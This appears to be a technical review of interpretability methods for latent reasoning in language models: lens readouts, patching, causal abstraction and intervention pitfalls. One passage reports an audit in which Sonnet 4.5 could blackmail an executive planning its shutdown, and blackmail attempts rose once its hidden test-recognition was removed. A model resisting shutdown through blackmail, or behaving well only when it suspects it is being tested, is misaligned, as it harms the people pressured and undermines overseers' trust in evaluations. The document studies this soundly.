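A broader ablation fits their explanation. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. Doing this across the widest band of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. On GSM8K, the ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing the steps may have made the model less dependent on hidden intermediate values.

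### What persuaded Neel Nanda

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who wrote the patching guide with Heimersheim, to review the work publicly. He considered it strong evidence that models keep intermediate values in a kind of working memory that many later computations can use. He thought the Jacobian lens gives useful but approximate access to that memory, and that other methods could too.

The two-hop swaps impressed Nanda, but he considered another explanation for them. For a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might process a general sense of "Frenchness" and the request for a capital in parallel, then combine them to reach Paris without first identifying France. This would also explain why one swap can change the answers to several questions about a country. But Nanda thought it unlikely, because swapping the country and swapping the capital should then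 work about equally well at the same depth, and in Claude they did not.

The evidence from another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, is less clear. Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built their own Jacobian lens for it and reproduced many of the findings. But on some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the answer and swapping the middle term worked about equally well. Some models may therefore answer some two-hop questions in parallel.

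Nanda found other experiments even harder to explain away. In one, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens returned "fight" before the model wrote any of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it.

In another experiment, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and a last outcome that had made the model happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens returned words such as "repeat" or "switch". When the researchers swapped these between the happy and sad versions, the model's choice changed in both directions. Nanda could think of no good reason for the model to store "switch" at that point except to choose between A and B. He also found the ordered values 21, 42 and 49 persuasive, partly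 because a method that did not use the lens gave the same order.

### Generating hypotheses and testing them

Nanda still expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single-token name and, because it averages slopes over general text, to return some concepts that aren't there. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. If a lens direction only partly matches the model's own direction for a concept, removing the lens direction leaves some of the concept behind, and pushing hard against it also adds an unwanted change.

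His group saw this in Qwen. The model usually recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". On ambiguous sentences like this one, the lens often returned a Chinese token meaning "what does it mean". Removing that token's direction generally had no effect, but pushing the hidden state away from it made the model respond with nutritional information. Random directions had little or no effect. A removal test alone would have suggested that the direction was unimportant.

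Nanda therefore recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, and less for confirming them. In one audit, a tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging misconduct by Anthropic, and the model ignored them. The lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results. This suggested that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through the text it retrieves. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation himself.

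He is more doubtful about an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens returned "fake" and "fictional", and the model often wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 of 180 to 13.

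Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model's hidden recognition of the test helped keep it from blackmail. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing words like "test". Since the model's output depends on what it has already written, the missing words could have changed its decision. He still expects the hidden recognition to have some real effect, because even the unedited runs that never mentioned a test contained no blackmail. To separate the two effects, one could keep the written reasoning the same and change only the hidden states.

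### The "gcd" case

A concept in the readout can also point to a real calculation even if its own direction has no effect. Nanda's group asked Qwen 3.6 27B for the least common multiple (LCM) of two numbers. On every such question they tested, the lens returned "gcd", for greatest common divisor. One standard way to find an LCM is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, this gives:

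27 × 90 / 9 = 270

The direction for the word "gcd" did not affect the answer. The word names a type of quantity, while the calculation needs its value, which is 9 in this case. The lack of effect therefore doesn't show that the readout was a mere association, though it could have been one, since textbooks often mention the two concepts together. The group then looked for directions for values such as 9 and 3 without using the lens. For each possible divisor, they averaged the hidden states at the end of 20 prompts with that divisor, then subtracted the average over all the divisors.

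When they swapped the direction for 9 with the one for 3, the model answered 810, exactly what the formula predicts:

27 × 90 / 3 = 810

The model therefore seems to use the divisor, even though the readable word "gcd" has no detectable effect. If the researchers had tested only that word, they might have dismissed a correct hypothesis.

The swap does not show the order of operations, since dividing 90 by 3 first and then multiplying by 27 also gives 810. The group also did not try to rule out other methods that the model may use alongside this one. In addition, a common multiple that is too large is a natural mistake for this kind of question. The evidence would therefore be strongest if swaps to several other divisors each gave the predicted multiple, and did so much more often than random edits of the same size.

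### The same tests on looped models

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the lens to two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro has 48 layers and runs all of them four times. Its training also required that the model's output layer could decode the state at the end of each loop. Huginn is the recurrent-depth model in which Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, and here it ran its four-block loop 16 times. Qwen 3.6 27B, which runs each layer once, served as the comparison:

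| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions answered correctly without a swap | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Two-hop swaps that gave the predicted answer | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Swaps of a concept named in the prompt | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Wang and Reid attribute part of Huginn's low rate to its limited ability, since a swap can hardly redirect reasoning that the model can't do. But limited ability doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Even if every successful swap was on a question the model could normally answer, swaps would have worked on only about 20% of those questions for Huginn, compared with about 60% for Ouro and over 80% for Qwen.

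In Ouro, edits worked better when they persisted through the later loops. For concepts named in the prompt, Wang and Reid's swaps succeeded in 38% of trials when applied in the second, third and fourth loops together, but in only 21% when applied in the second loop alone, 29% in the third alone and 25% in the fourth alone.

The early and late edits failed for different reasons. When edits in the second loop failed, the new answer's median rank rose to 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops had apparently recomputed the original answer from the prompt. Edits in the fourth loop failed because the original answer was already in first place by then.

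Removing a single concept's direction was even more misleading. It made the second loop look unimportant because Ouro could recover from the loss. Ouro kept all 42 of its correct answers when Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction in that loop, but only 6 when they removed the ten lens directions that best described each state. Removing ten random directions left 87% to 97% of answers intact across the three models.

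Huginn's answers stayed readable across rounds because the model kept recomputing them from the prompt, not because it stored them. The model feeds an encoding of the prompt back into its loop in every round. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable from the second or third round until the last. When Wang and Reid cut off the prompt input from the eighth round onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one round, and then to chance. When they replaced the input with the encoding of another prompt, the model always gave the other prompt's answer, even if they made the change as late as the twelfth round.

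Wang and Reid also argue that the Jacobian lens cannot detect content that is not currently affecting the next word, because the lens consists entirely of effects on the output. This seems too strong. The lens averages those effects over other texts, so a direction that often affects the output elsewhere remains visible even when it has no effect in the current text. That is how "Spanish" could appear in the readout even though the model did not rely on it to continue the passage. The lens is more likely to miss content in directions that rarely affect the output in any text, or whose effects cancel out in the average.

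## Testing whether each decoded step feeds the next

The swaps described so far change one hidden value and look at the answer. If a decoded trace such as "8, then 16, then 24" is right, the model computes the 16 from the 8, so changing the 8 should change the 16 first and then the answer. Most of the evidence above doesn't test these links. For example, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search arranges decoded numbers in a graph with arrows from operands to results, but it takes the arrows from the gold trace. Chang and colleagues replaced a whole sequence of latent thoughts at once, which can't test the links between them.

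The answer alone can easily hide a missing link. Here are three ways to solve the team problem, all of which would decode to 8, 16 and 24:

- Gold trace: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.
- Tripling: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 3 = 24. This algorithm also computes 8 × 2 = 16 but never uses it.
- Separate sums: 3 + 5 = 8 and, independently, 3 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

| Algorithm | Second value after 8 → 9 | Answer after 8 → 9 | Answer after only 16 → 18 |
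|---|---|---|---|
| Gold trace | 18 | 27 | 26 |
| Tripling | 18 | 27 | 24 |
| Separate sums | 16 | 25 | 26 |

If a researcher replaces the 8 with a 9 and gets 27, she has good evidence that the model uses the 8, but she can't tell the gold trace from tripling. If she replaces only the 16 and gets 26, she can't tell the gold trace from separate sums. Of the three, only the gold trace gives 27 in the first test and 26 in the second.

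### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction makes such tests systematic by comparing a network with a program variable by variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages. The researcher first writes an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour. She then chooses an alignment, which maps each variable of the algorithm to part of the network's hidden states. Finally, she tests the alignment with interchange interventions, which patch activations from a source input into the network's run on a base input and make the matching replacement in the algorithm. If the alignment is correct, the network and the algorithm should produce the same output.

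Their example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing the base's first sum with the source's in the algorithm gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If the network stores that sum at the chosen location, making the same swap there should also produce 12.

For the team problem, the source could be a problem in which a team of 4 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 4 more. The source's subtotal is 9, so the original problem should now give 27, which differs from the source's own answer of 45.

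Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = P( network output after the swap = algorithm output after the same swap )

A network can answer every input correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that decides whether two inputs are both true. It is correct on all four possible input pairs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output, for an accuracy of 81.25%. That is only slightly above the 75% that an intervention with no effect would score, because replacing one truth value changes the correct output in only a quarter of the swaps. This baseline is usually much lower for arithmetic with many possible answers.

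Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the score uses only the algorithm's output, not its inner variables or causal graph. They conclude that researchers don't need to write out a full algorithm and can instead list the possible answers and state how a swap should change them. The same fact limits tests of a decoded trace, because a perfect score on swaps of the 8 alone would fit tripling as well as the gold trace.

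The formal definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) is stricter than the score. It requires every variable to match after an intervention, so when the 8 becomes 9, the 16 has to become 18. Decoding the later state after the swap could check this, but that relies on the readout. The framework also includes a test that doesn't, called a recursive interchange intervention. The researcher replaces the 8 with a 9, saves the resulting state at the place where the 16 should be, and copies only that state into an ordinary run. Under the gold trace, the saved state holds 18 and the answer becomes 26. Under tripling, the answer stays at 24 because the model doesn't use the 18, and under separate sums, it stays at 24 because the saved state still holds 16.

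### Distributed alignment search

All of these tests require knowing which part of a hidden state holds the 8. It may not be any particular set of the vector's numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that decides whether two inputs are both true. It computes two hidden numbers from inputs of 0 or 1:

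*h*₁ = 0.94 *x*₁ − 0.34 *x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34 *x*₁ + 0.94 *x*₂

The output is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. If *h*₁ stood for the first input, copying it from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would produce "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, because each hidden number mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden numbers by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, and every swap then agrees with the algorithm.

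Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent. In each trial, the researcher rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the state back. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's more often, while the network's own weights stay fixed. (More flexible maps than a rotation can reach high agreement too easily, so their success is weaker evidence.)

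Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The network agreed perfectly with an algorithm that first checks whether the objects in each pair are equal. They also applied the search to a language model that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. This model agreed perfectly with an algorithm that first checks whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split the aligned part of the state into a separate representation for each word, which showed that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

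A state that decodes as 8 could instead hold a 3 and a 5 that the model has not yet added. Swapping the pair for a 4 and a 5 would have the same effect as changing an 8 to a 9, so even perfect interchange accuracy would not show that the model had done the addition by that point. The researcher would also have to check whether she can change the 3 without changing the 5.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes one value and leaves the rest of the run alone. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead replaces every value that a hypothesis allows it to replace. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

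The method can replace a state that supposedly holds an 8 with the corresponding state from any other problem with a subtotal of 8, such as one about a team of 2 that recruits 6. It can replace a state that supposedly doesn't matter with one from any problem at all. It works backwards from the output and makes as many replacements as possible in the same run. If the hypothesis is that the answer depends only on the decoded 8 and 16, the method can use states from a random question in the direct route from the question to the answer. FORK, which computes its answer from the prompt, would then answer the random question and fail the test.

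The CODI experiment in which researchers averaged out the question's numbers comes close to testing whether each decoded step feeds the next. The original thoughts restored only part of the model's accuracy, so the decoded values don't seem to account for everything the model uses. But Redwood Research argues against substituting averages or zeros, because they can put the model in states it never normally reaches. Replacing a state with one from another problem keeps it realistic and removes only its connection to the current problem.

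A wrong hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing, because the method tests whether two states are interchangeable to the model, not what they encode. If the state thought to encode the subtotal, 8, really encoded twice the subtotal, problems with the same subtotal would still have the same value there, so the replacements would work equally well. A vague hypothesis that permits few replacements also passes more easily than a specific one.

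### Order along the chain

In some studies, intermediate values take effect in the order a chain would require. In the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5, the 21, the 42 and the 49 mattered at successively later layers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a transformer trained on multiplication. When the researchers copied a state for a carry of 5 into a problem with a carry of 10, the model answered as if the carry were 5 in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. Carries that depend on a chain of earlier columns mostly took effect only in these later blocks. However, the carry into the final column took effect by block 1, although it should come last in a strict chain.

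Even if decoded values appear in order, one may not feed the next, because a model could compute them independently at different depths. Chang and colleagues offer a weaker kind of ordering as evidence of structured reasoning. They trained a function to assign each state along the latent sequence a lower "energy" than the one before, and it did so at every step in 99% of sequences. The function may have learned only to recognise each thought's position.

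### Influence between latent thoughts

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li and colleagues try to measure the links themselves. They zero the thought at step *t*, let the model recompute the later thoughts, and stop it at a later step *s*. They then measure how much the intervention has changed the probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer:

*W*(*t*, *s*) = E[ KL( usual probabilities at *s* ‖ probabilities at *s* after zeroing *t* ) ]

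The average is taken over the answer's tokens and the test problems. Six thoughts give fifteen such pairs, which form the influence matrix. For comparison, Li and colleagues divided written solutions into up to six steps and zeroed the state at the last token of each step.

In written reasoning on GSM8K, at least 60% of the total influence ran between neighbouring steps. Neighbours make up five of the fifteen pairs of steps, so an even spread would give 33%. In Coconut and CODI, much less of the influence ran between neighbours, and more of it reached the last steps. Coconut's strongest links often ran from an early thought straight to the final one. CODI also didn't follow a simple chain, but this pattern was less consistent across base models.

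Li and colleagues interpret the long links as influence that bypasses the thoughts in between, but their measure can't establish this because it includes effects that pass through those thoughts. Suppose a model holds 8 in its first thought, 16 in its second, and 24 in its third. Zeroing the first thought disrupts both later thoughts. But after the second thought the model has not yet computed 24, so the probability of 24 may be low with or without the intervention. The measured influence of the first thought would then be small on the second and large on the third, even though the model works strictly step by step. A test for a real bypass would zero the first thought while holding the second at its usual value.

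*W* also doesn't test whether the 8 determines the 16, because it measures changes in support for the final answer rather than in the next decoded value.

As in tests of the final answer, zeroing a step may disrupt the model only because it needed a vector of ordinary size at that position. If the next step uses the decoded number, replacing an 8 with a 9 should produce an 18 there, but zeroing gives no particular number to check for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may push the model outside its normal range, but they did not include the influence matrix when they compared zeroing with other replacements.

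### Early preference and late commitment

If a model has settled on an answer before it forms the intermediate values, the decoded trace can't be the source of that answer. Li and colleagues studied when models settle, using StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept those that produced both answers. At every latent step, they scored how much support remained for the less favoured answer:

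*SS*(*t*) = min( *p*(yes), *p*(no) )

When they used the model's own probabilities for each answer, the score was low from the first step, so the output already strongly favored one answer. When they instead used probabilities from a probe on the hidden states, the score stayed much higher and dropped only at the last step. They conclude that the output shows an early preference while the hidden states keep the alternative answer available until late.

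The second half of that conclusion is less secure. A probe that finds little information about the answer will give both options a probability near 50%, so the score will be high even if the state represents neither option. Coconut and CODI also normally compute the same thoughts on every run of the same question, so unless the sampling changed the thoughts too, the probe had no basis for predicting which answer a particular run would give.

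A model's early preference for an answer can change. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the answer probabilities in Huginn, the recurrent-depth model, on multiple-choice questions. Huginn often favoured one option tentatively, then either settled on it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, usually away from the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and switching improved accuracy by 34%. But these changes in the output don't show which intermediate values caused them.

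### How CODI handles longer chains

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, the study in which Liang and Pan trained CODI on modular arithmetic, combines decoding with patching on problems where every step is known. Each step multiplies the current state by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus, usually 50:

*sₜ* = *sₜ₋₁* · *xₜ* + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 3, 5 and 2, the first state is 3, the intermediate state is 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, and the answer is 16 × 2 + 1 = 33. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem. Their main model is a small transformer with three layers and six latent thoughts.

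On two-hop problems, the logit lens decoded the intermediate state from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The researchers tested which of these copies affect the answer by corrupting the second input and then restoring states from the correct run one position at a time. Restoring the marker that opens latent reasoning recovered every correct answer at the best layer. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring any of the last four recovered none. The intermediate state could therefore be decoded from the last four thoughts even though it had no detectable effect there. These copies might still serve as backups, since the test shows only that none of them is sufficient alone.

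When the researchers corrupted the third input, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect, but restoring the position just before the answer could recover every correct answer. This also helps explain the first result. If the thoughts had carried the final answer, 33, restoring them should have repaired the output whichever input was corrupted. They seem to carry the 16, which the model combines with the 2 only after the latent reasoning ends.

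The results on three-hop problems come closest to showing a decoded chain. The first intermediate state appeared early in the latent thoughts, and the second appeared near the marker that closes them. Patching gave a matching order. Restoring the early thoughts worked best when the first or second input was corrupted, restoring the closing marker worked best for the third, and restoring the answer position worked best for the fourth. The full pattern appeared in most training runs, but not all.

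Even here, Liang and Pan did not directly test whether one state feeds the next. With 7 as a fourth input, the states after the 16 are 33 and 32. Replacing the 16 with a 20 should change the 33 to 41 and the answer to 38. They counted only how often the original answer returned, which doesn't show that the first intermediate state produced the second.

In chains of four or more hops, the researchers could usually decode only the last one or two intermediate states. On a seven-hop problem, for example, they could decode the last two of six. Adding more latent thoughts didn't help. They tried between 1 and 20 on problems with 31 hops and could still decode only the last one or two states.

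As noted earlier, a composite modulus lets the model forget much of the history. If an input shares a factor *d* with the modulus, multiplying by it merges every *d* possible states into one. Modulo 50, only 20 of the 49 possible inputs share no factor, so the chance that five inputs in a row preserve all the information is about 1%. With a prime modulus, every input preserves it. Accuracy, averaged over problems of up to 32 inputs, broadly follows this:

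| Modulus | No reasoning steps | CODI | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 48 = 2⁴ × 3 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 50 = 2 × 5² | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

The result for 46 suggests that the kind of forgetting matters as well as how often it happens. About half of the inputs share a factor with 46, but nearly all of those inputs erase only whether the state was odd or even. The remainder modulo 23 is lost only when the input is 23, so the model still has to keep track of most of the history.

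CODI's short traces are therefore not simply failed copies of the written solution, although a search for the complete gold trace would count the discarded states as missing reasoning. Training on written solutions seems to encourage the shortcut, which remained when Liang and Pan removed the distillation loss but disappeared when they also stopped training the model on the written steps.

A transformer with no latent thoughts sometimes showed a more complete chain. In a three-layer model trained only on final answers, each intermediate state became decodable at the next input, while the model was still reading the question. The pattern was fragile and disappeared in a five-layer version. But it means the steps of a calculation can be present in the question's hidden states even when a search of the latent thoughts finds only the last step.

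## How interventions can mislead

Suppose changing a decoded 8 to a 9 changes the answer from 16 to 18. Concluding that the model uses the 8 assumes that the edit acted on the model's normal calculation. An edit can instead produce the predicted answer through a calculation the model never performs on its own. It can also leave the answer unchanged because it missed the copy of the 8 that the model uses.

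### Edited states that the model never produces

Suppose a model's hidden states for some category fill a disc of radius 1. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and patches it into the state (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patches like this eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

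They also tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping directions found by a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from each other.

This is not always a problem. If later layers ignore the direction in which the state has moved, the edit has the same effect as one that stayed in range. The danger is that an unusual state may activate parts of the network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues show this in a small network that receives a state (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄) and computes three units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

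*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75 *h*₁ + 0.25 *h*₂ + 0.5 *h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

If the units add up to more than 0, the network assigns the input to class A, and otherwise to class B. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

| State | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
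| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Third state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Fourth state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit works in both cases. But in the first, it works only through *u*₃, which is 0 for every natural state, so we can't learn from this result how the network normally recognises class A.

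One proposed safeguard is to move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. Here this cancels the effect, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edit worked only by leaving the natural range. However, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A states, and the network assigns that average to class B. An average of natural states can therefore behave differently from every state that went into it. This is a reason for caution about experiments that patch in averages, although the same-value averages in the team problem seem to have worked like ordinary thoughts.

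Side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context input to their network. With the first edited state, the network switches to C once the context input exceeds 0.75, although no natural state leads to C when that input is below 1. A researcher who tested the edit only at lower values would miss the switch. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far edited states stray from natural ones and repeat the edits in varied contexts.

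They also tried to reduce the problem through training, by adding a penalty for the distance between an edited state and a target, the average of natural states that already have the intended values. To change an 8 to a 9 in a problem that multiplies by 2, the target would be the average state over problems with a subtotal of 9 and a multiplier of 2. In a synthetic task, training on this penalty alone cut the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still gave the predicted output more than 99% of the time. They also transferred better to a new set of classes. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. But even an edit that stays closer to natural states may switch on a silent unit, and nobody has a general method for telling harmful deviations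 from harmless ones.

Copying a whole latent thought from another run avoids part of the problem, because the model produced that vector itself. But it produced the vector for a different question, so the later layers may still receive a combination of vector and question that doesn't occur in normal runs.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific failure, which they call an interpretability illusion. It arises when a researcher patches one direction in a hidden state instead of the whole state. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patch is:

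*h*′ = *h* + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*) *v*

Their example is a network that copies its input *x*. It computes the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and then the output 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The third unit carries *x* to the output. The first unit also holds *x*, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second unit could change the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with the input 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But so does patching the diagonal direction between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Along this direction the two runs differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the state:

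| What the researcher patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second units completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second. Neither unit passes on the input in an ordinary run, but the patch makes it look as if their diagonal does. Replacing the full values of both units removes the effect, because the second unit then keeps its usual value of 0.

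Both successful patches put the network in states that never occur in an ordinary run, where the first and third units are always equal. The patch on the third unit is still a fair test because the output ignores the first unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They gave it sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, mention John again as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient's name. The model predicts "Mary". Earlier work had traced part of this to a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributed little. That block expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space have no effect on its output. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal inside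 the block and another in the residual stream after it. They then removed from each direction the part that later components don't read. (For the residual stream, they could only approximate this part.)

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the lead of the right name | Wrong name came first |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
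| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the block comes from a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole block does not help at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a position has to pass, and checking more than the final answer.

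Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test for these directions rejects good explanations. Their example is the third unit of the copying network, which plainly carries the value. When they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch produced 1.8 instead of 5.

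That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction, which Wu and colleagues did not rescale to 1 as the patching formula requires. They expected rescaling to strengthen their case, but after rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. The diagonal direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. This is because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, and any patch along it copies the other run's answer. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails here, but for a different reason than the one they gave. The test can tell us more in GPT-2, where the block's output depends on up to 768 directions.

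Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. They argue that Makelov and colleagues found no relevant structure, because the patch changes the top-ranked name in only 4.2% of cases. The other measure, the share of the right name's lead that the patch removes, can be high even when behaviour doesn't change. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half its lead. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components may send the same signal, so even one with a partial effect matters. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model repeat the other prompt's answer.

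When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is the most persuasive evidence that the original direction is misleading, because a direction that can be found whatever the weights are can't reveal much about what the model learned. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction for the signal, with 70% accuracy.

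The latent thoughts of Coconut and CODI come from the residual stream, so patches on them should be less prone to this failure than patches inside a feed-forward block. The risk also depends on how researchers choose a direction. Distributed alignment search trains the direction to produce the predicted answer, so it will use a dormant pathway if that helps. Gurnee and colleagues did not choose their lens directions for "spider" and "ant" by whether swapping them changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the success of that swap is better evidence.

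### Erasing too little or too much

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) proposed another kind of intervention, which erases a property from a model's hidden states and measures how the model's predictions change. It found that a probe's high accuracy does not mean that the model uses the property. The method is reliable only if the erasure removes the property without damaging other information, which Harding's test for use also requires.

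Canby, Davies and colleagues (*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, 2024) measured how well edits to BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, meet both requirements. In "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". An edit to the subject's grammatical number should therefore change whether the state encodes "boy" as singular or plural, without changing the encoded number of "keys". To check this, Canby, Davies and colleagues trained separate probes on sentences in which the numbers of the two nouns varied independently.

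Completeness measures how closely the probe's output for the targeted property matches the intended result. For a replacement, such as singular to plural, it is:

*C* = 1 − *d*(probe's output after the edit, intended value)

Here *d* is the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is simply the difference in the probability of either one. If the probe gives plural a probability of 90% after the edit, *C* is 0.9. For an erasure, the intended result is that the probe gives each of the *k* possible values the same probability, and the distance is rescaled so that *C* still runs from 0 to 1:

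*C* = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) · *d*(probe's output after the edit, equal probabilities)

If the probe still gives singular 90% after an erasure, the distance is 0.4 and *C* is only 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little the probe's output for the other property moves:

*S* = 1 − *d*(output after, output before) / *m*

where *m* is the largest distance possible from the starting point. Hewitt and Liang used the same word for something else, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, *R* = 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), so an edit that does nothing scores 0 even though it is perfectly selective.

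These are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
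| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The methods that erase a property are the least reliable because they leave most of it decodable. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but replaces the property's value instead of erasing it, which explains the large gap between them. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer.

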